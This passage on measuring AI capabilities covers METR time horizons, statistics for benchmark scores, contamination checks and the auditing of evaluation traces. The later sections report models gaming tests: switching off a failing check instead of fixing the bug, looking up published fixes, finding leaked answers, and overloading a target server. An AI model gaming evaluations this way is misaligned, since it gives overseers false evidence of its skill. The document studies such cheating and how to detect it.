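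Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas the fitted curves would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Ten tasks attempted six times each therefore provide much less evidence than sixty separate tasks.

### Why the upper limit disappears

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten that take sixteen hours each, and a model gets one attempt at each. If it passes five, its true pass rate on such tasks is between about 19% and 81%, with 95% confidence. That range is wide, but it bounds the pass rate from above and below, and the model's horizon is probably around sixteen hours.

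If the model passes all ten sixteen-hour tasks, the evaluator can still calculate a lower limit on its true pass rate for tasks of that length. A model with a true pass rate of 74% would pass all ten only 5% of the time, so 74% is the one-sided 95% lower limit. The evaluator can't set an upper limit below 100%, because a model that never fails such tasks would get the same result.

On a logistic curve with β at 1, a pass rate of 74% on sixteen-hour tasks corresponds to a time horizon of about 46 hours, so that becomes the lower limit. A model with a horizon of 1,600 hours would pass all ten tasks 91% of the time, and one with a horizon of 16,000 hours would do so 99% of the time, so ten passes can't distinguish between them.

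Even the 46-hour lower limit depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If β is 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.6, the same pass rate gives a lower limit of 92 hours. An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a curve can say only that the model passes at least 74% of sixteen-hour tasks.

### METR's suite from January to May 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision of its task suite that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks METR removed or corrected had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, because timing skilled people on day-long tasks is expensive.

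The extra long tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, as METR wanted, from 21 hours on the old suite to 12 hours on the new one. The old upper end was more than four times the estimate.

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and corrected this in March to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The table compares Opus 4.6 with earlier models.

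| Model | Tasks in suite | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 228 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The lower limit stays at roughly half the estimate throughout. Only the upper limit becomes very large, because of how METR calculates the interval. A program draws a new suite at random from the existing tasks, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. When a model fails few tasks, some of the random suites contain hardly any of its failures, and the horizons fitted to those suites are much higher.

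Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but thinks the underlying results are impressive. She counts 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. This is solid evidence that the model could do day-long tasks of this type, even if its exact time horizon is uncertain.

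In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, where it reached at least 16 hours. METR also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

### How much the estimate depends on the analysis

With so few failures, analytical choices that had hardly mattered for earlier models began to affect the estimates noticeably. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published by METR in March 2026, examines the main ones, mostly using Opus 4.6.

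The correction from 14.5 to 12 hours was one of them. METR's software had included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had lengthened recent horizons. Removing it shortened them by up to 20%.

Barry altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises its far end, where there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

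Barry also tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable choices, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's method. Nearly all stayed within the published interval, but the interval is so wide that this is a weak test.

The choice of tasks matters more. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. Earlier models' estimates also depended heavily on a few tasks, though at different task lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December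 2025, points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them, which changed the shape of its whole curve.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's March analysis found that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks that look longest, because that group includes a disproportionate number of overestimates. Barry simulated this effect and found that it shortened Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 25% to 40%, but he is very unsure of the figure.

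Another error makes the time horizons too short. METR times tasks using only successful human attempts, so a task that defeats most people and takes the best one three hours counts as a three-hour task. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains in a January note for METR (2026) that METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included them and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which is about the same size as Barry's correction but in the opposite direction. There is no good reason to apply one correction without the other, so a sensible reading of "12 hours" is somewhere between several hours and a few days of human work.

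### Why the growth rate is sturdier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, from late November 2026, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is how long it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

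If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles. A model whose horizon was four times as long as its predecessor's is still two doublings ahead, and those doublings took the same amount of time.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. Suppose the best horizon goes from one hour to sixteen in sixteen months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the sixteen-hour tasks really take people eight hours while the one-hour tasks are measured correctly, there were only three doublings, and each took more than five months. Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who notes that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in the estimates would distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that such an error could also arise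 if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but he couldn't test this.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

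Even a reliable record of past growth isn't enough to predict future growth. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

### Measuring difficulty without a stopwatch

Human time is a convenient measure of difficulty, but a task that takes people a long time isn't always hard for a model. Item-response theory, a set of methods psychologists developed for exams, estimates difficulty from the results instead. A task must be hard if only the strongest models pass it, and since a model's strength is in turn judged by the difficulty of the tasks it passes, the two are estimated together. The estimates are the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of passes and failures. In the simplest version, the Rasch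 model, the logarithm of the odds of success equals the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. METR's method is similar but uses the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian used this approach to check METR's assumption that each doubling of human time raises difficulty by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared those difficulties with the human times. The assumption was about right over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

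When Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend to fit the flat stretch, it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight version on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The criticism therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for current models.

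Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track a real underlying ability well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

They don't think anyone can assume the same for longer tasks. The relation between human time and difficulty could flatten again somewhere past 30 hours, or steepen, and a straight-line fit would not predict either change.

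A time horizon describes a model's ability only on one collection of tasks, and only if human time predicts the model's success on them. Kwa says that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because models process images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded, although price should roughly reflect the hours required.

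### The harder suite of November 2026

METR released a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence, which covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

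In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this far too low and expected more than 100 hours. She also suspected that her colleagues at METR might struggle to create new tasks of the same kind that could measure a horizon that long.

Growth rates from the old and new suites aren't directly comparable, since changing the tasks in the January revision was enough to shift the doubling time by more than a month. But the new results suggest that the best models kept improving quickly after the old suite could no longer measure them.

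The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that a program can't easily grade work when people disagree about what counts as a good result, or when it takes a long time to find out whether the result was good. Deciding which question a research team should study next is an example.

METR included some tasks that call for judgement, and models remain weaker at these than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised simple readings of AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

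Very long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra argues that much month-long and year-long work is more like this than it first appears. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split up a month of software development. If most long projects can be divided this way, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might, with good record-keeping, make progress on projects of any size. A time horizon of 1,000 hours would then mean little more than one of 100. Cotra doubts that this approach would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. Her colleague suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need.

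### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Evaluators can also keep measuring ability by combining many benchmarks instead of relying on one suite. Researchers at Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2025 to do this, giving each model a single number. The index also uses item-response theory, but as Nguyen and Fithian explain, it doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time. As a result, it can include benchmarks on which nobody has timed people, but its points have no everyday meaning.

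The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Under the Rasch rule, the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty. In an example with an easy benchmark and a hard one, the easy benchmark's difficulty can be set at 0.

- Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. Its odds are even, so its ability is 0.
- Model B takes both. It scores 88% on the easy one, which puts its ability at 2, and 27% on the hard one, which is what a model of ability 2 would score if the difficulty were 3.
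- Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 4.

C is therefore four units above A, and the evaluator can predict that it would score about 98% on the easy benchmark. Both figures depend on B's results. If B's training data had included some of the hard benchmark's answers, that benchmark would seem easier than it is, and the evaluator would underestimate C's ability. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, so one bad result has less effect, but a fault shared by most of those models could still distort the estimates.

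It also assumes that one number can describe a model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer gets a middling value, which changes if Epoch AI adds more mathematics benchmarks.

Measuring how fast models improve requires a stronger assumption about the scale than ranking them does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and describes this as twice the progress on Epoch's index. Saying that progress doubled assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point further down. The statistical model defines its units so that this holds for the odds of passing a task, but we can't infer from this that each point also represents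 an equal change in a model's usefulness or in the danger it poses.

Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons to estimate horizons longer than METR's suite can measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checked such conversions against figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 from Google's.

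Naam concludes that the popular charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right that nobody should read a converted horizon as a description of office work. But the companies' figures come from messy, real tasks, while METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so some gap would exist even if the conversion were perfect. His comparison can't separate the effect of these task differences from the effect of extrapolating the index beyond the data.

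Evaluators who combine benchmarks still need tasks that the best models fail. In the example above, a model that scores 98% on the hard benchmark gets an ability of 6.9, one that scores 99% gets 7.6, and at 100% the best-fitting ability is infinite. The step from 98% to 99% raises the ability estimate nearly eighteen times as much as the step from 50% to 51%, so one wrong answer key can change the estimate for a model near 100% more than a dozen real improvements would for a model near 50%.

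## Checking whether the model had seen or trained for the questions

Treating a time horizon or an index score as a measure of ability assumes that the model worked out the answers it got right. If it saw the questions in training, or found the answers during the test, it may do worse on new questions than its score suggests. An evaluator has to establish whether this happened and how many points it added, though good evidence is much harder to get for the second question.

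### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for strings of text that appear in both. OpenAI looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method finds copies but misses reworded or translated questions. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models because the developers keep it secret.

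In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these searches miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that matched test questions in meaning rather than wording. A second model then classified a match as a duplicate if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming-contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Even exact copies remained in the training data, covering at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

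The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain many times, and practising that isn't cheating. To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, with and without reworded versions of 125 problems from a reasoning test called MuSR. The duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points on another 125 MuSR problems that had no duplicates in the training set. A model can therefore gain points on questions it has never seen, and a search of its training data for those questions would find nothing. However, the duplicates made up 5% of the examples, and the effect could be quite different in a full-scale training run.

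### Canary strings and reciting from memory

Benchmark makers can put a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for and filter out. BIG-bench introduced the practice in 2022. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on an AI forum, reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce a canary string. Their training data must therefore have included a document containing the string, but not necessarily a test, because bloggers writing about evaluations use the strings too. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google filters by the text of the questions instead, which also catches copies without a canary. A model's failure to produce the string is weak evidence that its training data excluded the test, because anyone who reposts a test can leave the string out.

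Evaluators can also ask a model to complete a question from memory, but if they supply the first half, the model may guess the rest. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* by testing whether models would write out questions that weren't in the prompt. They gave four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after answering. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the options and the reference answer.

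Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval this way, in one case down to the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1%. A result like ERNIE's is hard to explain unless the test was in the training data. But the method can produce false alarms. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, because the test consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, and a model shown one sentence can easily write the other. The method can also miss a test that a model has seen but does not recite.

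Qin and colleagues then counted every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last among the four models. This is a worst-case score because it assumes ERNIE could not have answered any of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. The published figures can also be used to calculate ERNIE's score on the questions it did not recite.

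| Benchmark | Share recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Score on recited questions | Score on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE scored about six points higher on the questions it could recite, a far smaller difference than the fall from 91% to 17% suggests. ERNIE may also have seen the questions it couldn't recite, so this may not be a comparison of seen and unseen questions. The recitation test gives strong evidence that ERNIE had seen these benchmarks, but it can't show what ERNIE would have scored if it hadn't.

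An agent's written reasoning can reveal that it has been exposed to a test. Qin and colleagues repeated a test that searches this reasoning for rules that appear only in the hidden grader. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed four vocal ranges that the grader checks but the instructions never mention. The model could have learned these ranges from a harmony textbook, so the comparison with its predecessor, Kimi K3, matters more than this example. An automatic judge found that K3.1 Pro stated such rules in 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 in only one. The researchers who devised the test also edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the old rule.

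### Comparing old questions with new or altered ones

To measure the effect of exposure, an evaluator needs questions the model can't have seen, such as those written after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Suppose a model gets 80% on contest problems from before its cutoff and 65% on later ones. The later problems may be harder, so the evaluator also tests an older model whose training data ends before either set was written. If that model drops from 60% to 50%, difficulty probably explains about ten points of the first model's fifteen-point drop, and exposure might explain the other five.

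*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a version of this check for whole benchmarks, looking for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release. Comparisons by date depend on an accurate training cutoff, and developers may add newer data late in training. These comparisons also miss new questions that follow a familiar pattern.

Evaluators can also reword the old questions or change their numbers. Rewording alone is a weak check, because a model that remembers a question may still recognise it in new words. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that tested twenty ways to update a benchmark, using ten models and five benchmarks. No method that kept the meaning of the questions gave significantly better protection than the original questions across all five.

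Changing what a question asks for is a stronger check but can change its difficulty. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects they concern. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. They suggest that the models had overfitted to the familiar tasks. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, as they also would if the altered tasks were harder. Some changes, such as requiring lowercase filenames, hardly make a task harder, but a model might miss such a requirement through carelessness even if it had never seen the original.

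*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) recommends that evaluators choose how to change the questions before scoring any model, then report scores on both the original and changed versions with margins of error. This stops an evaluator from trying many changes and reporting only the one that produces the largest drop.

### Building a fresh parallel test

The most thorough check is to write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote new problems without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers disagreed. They also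 matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 problems written.

To see how to use such a test, suppose a model gets 92% on an old test of 1,300 questions and 86% on a new one of 1,200. The gap is six points, and its standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08/1,300 + 0.86 × 0.14/1,200) = 0.0125

or 1.25 points. The gap is 4.8 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. If the new test had only 100 questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

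The new test might still be harder. To check, the evaluator gives both tests to a reference model of similar strength that could not have seen the old questions. Suppose it scores 90% on the old test and 88.5% on the new one. That 1.5-point gap estimates the difference in difficulty, which leaves 4.5 points of the first model's gap unexplained. Subtracting one gap from the other adds uncertainty, so the standard error rises to about 1.8 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 8 points. The first model probably benefited from exposure, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Using several reference models or comparing the models question by question would narrow the range.

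Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether GSM1k was as difficult as GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests the tests were similarly difficult, though a group that small could miss a difference of a tenth. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests, but they solved few problems on either. More convincingly, several strong models did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Their scores should have dropped too if GSM1k had been much harder.

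The worst models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more. Still, Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems despite a 6% drop. These models are now obsolete and the problems are far too easy for current ones, but GSM1k is still the clearest published example of the method.

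The closest recent equivalent for a leading model is Anthropic's check of Claude Mythos Preview on CharXiv Reasoning, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers. *Section 6* and *Benchmark Contamination*, two pages of public notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, summarise the check. Most of the test's questions and answers had been in the training data, so Anthropic made a parallel "remix" of 100 questions. All the models it tested did slightly better on the remix, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect. The result rules out a large effect but not a small one, because with 100 questions and a score of around 85%, the margin of error is seven points either way, and a slightly easier remix could hide a modest benefit from memorisation.

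For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model rate how likely each of Mythos Preview's fixes was to have come from memory. According to the notes page *swe bench*, the rater looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser limits on which fixes to exclude, and Mythos Preview stayed ahead at every limit. This method catches only memorization that leaves visible traces in the code. Anthropic was right to leave out the score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because the training data contained many of the images and equivalent questions were hard to write, so nobody could have interpreted the result.

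### Finding answers during the test

A model with web access can find a test's answers even if its training data contained none of them. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of contamination can differ from one run of the test to the next. A benchmark that is safe for a model without web access may be useless for one that finds a page of answers. Evaluators therefore have to examine the trace of each run to see which pages the model opened and whether it worked out its answer or copied it.

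Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction to the model's BrowseComp score, made in March, a month after the model's release. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure facts on the web. An improved system for detecting cheating had flagged solutions that the original system missed. In the version where several copies of the model work together, the improved system flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

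In the single-agent version, the new system flagged three more problems. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had done the same with the 11 multi-agent problems, the multi-agent score would have fallen by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The model could also find most of the flagged answers legitimately, so rerunning the problems gave a fairer estimate of its ability.

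The effect on the score was tiny and hardly changes how Opus 4.6 compares with other models. But the first detection system missed all of these cases, and the second may have missed others. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. The result applies only to this model on this test, and a later model that is better at searching might find more leaked answers. Models have also looked up solutions on cybersecurity tasks.

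### Training for a test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles a test. In December 2025, the critic who pointed out how few mid-length tasks METR's original suite contained argued that the suite was vulnerable to this. The best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 tasks were that long. A public document described the tasks' topics, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could buy or generate similar tasks for training, and passing one or two more of the suite's tasks would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. The critic didn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve their METR results, and noted that companies have their own reasons to train on these skills.

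In the replies, a METR researcher speaking personally said that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Another commenter noted that the trend extends over six years and appears in other sets of tasks. These are good defences of the long-term trend, but they don't show that any particular model's horizon is unaffected by targeted training. If every developer trained heavily on the same kinds of task, the trend on those tasks could be steeper than progress elsewhere.

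Training a model on code may really make it better at writing code, so training on a tested subject isn't necessarily gaming. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, to see whether the improvement carries over. In their experiments, training on duplicates of MuSR did not raise Olmo's score on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo scored close to chance on those, so the comparison is weak. Training on duplicates of MBPP raised Olmo's score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real gain in programming skill. By contrast, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, that scored well on leaderboards after training on public tests but did not become more capable in general.

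Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 discloses in a correction that the company had trained the model on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including the public test set. The reported scores came from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on, but it had practised the format more than a model without training on the public puzzles.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also get a misleadingly high score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site let a small group of companies test several variants privately and choose one score to publish. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most.

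If a company tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, by chance, average about 15 points above the variants' true strength. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Chance alone would produce an increase that large only if each rating had a standard error of about 65 points, so differences between the variants probably account for much of the increase.

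A leaderboard can remove the part of the advantage due to luck by discarding the votes from private testing and rating the chosen variant on new votes. The company could still gain an advantage by picking the variant whose style Arena voters liked best, which might be no better at other work. A published score is therefore easier to interpret if the developer also reports how many variants it tried.

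### What private and rotating tests can fix

Private questions stay out of the training data as long as they don't leak. But testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the GSM1k questions, but held back a few extra problems in case the test leaked.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private prevents only one of five kinds of contamination. A private medical test may use published case reports that the model has read. A test that asks a model to predict a scientific discovery is no use if the discovery is already in its training data. The questions may follow a pattern that the model has practised, or the model may find the answers during the test. Privacy also doesn't stop a benchmark from saturating once models can do the tasks.

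Private tests also make outsiders rely on whoever runs them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines private evaluators such as Scale AI and Chatbot Arena, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on a leaderboard. This can happen on Chatbot Arena even though users write the questions. Outsiders also can't check a fully private test for errors in the answer key, and such errors are common in public benchmarks.

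Rotating tests replace old questions with new ones, so a model gains little from having memorised last year's questions. The new questions may be easier or harder, which makes scores hard to compare between years. To compare them, evaluators can keep some old questions secret and reuse them in the new version, or run older models on the new questions. Rotation doesn't help if the new questions follow the old pattern, and a model with web access may find the answers as soon as someone posts them.

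## Checking whether passes were earned

A model can pass a test it has never seen without doing the task. An agent with a command line and an internet connection might find a published solution, read the answer in the test's own files, or alter something the grader relies on. The grader records a pass either way, so an evaluator has to read the trace of the run to find out whether the model earned it.

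### What counts as cheating

Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, so that a pass no longer shows the intended skill. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without accomplishing the task.

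CAISI found both in its own logs. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 looked up later versions of the software it was supposed to repair that already contained the fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, switched off a failing check instead of correcting the bug behind it. On CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a specific flaw, several models instead overloaded the server until it stopped responding.

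A model can cheat without intending to deceive. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as any shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope, whatever the model's reasons. That is the right definition for judging whether a pass is evidence of skill, but someone deciding whether to trust the model with real work also needs to know what the instructions said.

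Definitions of cheating differ in borderline cases, and this can change the results a great deal. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a competitor has to defeat a security measure to obtain a secret string, the flag. CAISI lists guessing the flag among the forms of cheating that never succeeded, while the security company Dreadnode, in a large study described below, doesn't count guesses as cheating. Every model in CAISI's logs tried guessing on at least one task, so the two rules would give very different counts of attempted cheating from the same logs.

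### Auditing a set of passes

An evaluator should therefore write the definition before looking at any results, with examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. The rules given to the model being tested should also be clear. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any further information about a flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the affected program. Rewriting the rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's audits.

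The evaluator next reads the traces of passes. Failed attempts can wait because they can't inflate the score. Nobody can read thousands of long traces closely, so after a first batch the evaluator has a model screen the rest. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a screen in which three models each read the trace, the list of prohibited behaviours, the original grade and the intended solution, then rate their confidence from 1 to 10 that cheating occurred. CAISI counts an average of at least 5 as a detection. While developing the screen, CAISI deliberately made it flag too many traces, because people can throw out false alarms but will never see the cases it misses.

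A flag from the screen is only a reason to investigate. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) did not treat an automatic flag as a finding until one of its authors had checked the original evidence. For programming tasks, *TestJack* (2026) instead requires its auditing agent to write a new test that exposes a fault in the passing code. The agent may not report a problem just because the trace looks suspicious. This method catches wrong solutions that the official tests let through, but it doesn't show whether the model gamed the tests or made an honest mistake.

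People then have to check some of the traces that the screen did not flag. Suppose a model passes 200 attempts. The screen flags 50 of them, and human reviewers confirm that 40 involved cheating. The reviewers also read 50 of the 150 unflagged passes, chosen at random, and find two more cases. That suggests about six cases among the 150 and about 46 in total, so the screen caught about 87% of the cheating.

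The score without cheated passes is then 154 out of 400, or 38.5%, against 50% with them. Because this estimate relies on finding two cases in a sample of only 50, the unflagged passes could plausibly include anywhere from 2 to 21 cheated ones, which puts the clean score between about 35% and 39.5%. An evaluator who skipped the unflagged traces would have reported 40% without noticing the error.

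The evaluator should report both scores. Where possible, they should also block the shortcut and rerun the tasks on which the model cheated, as Anthropic did for some of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp questions.

### Twenty-two models on 23 hacking tasks

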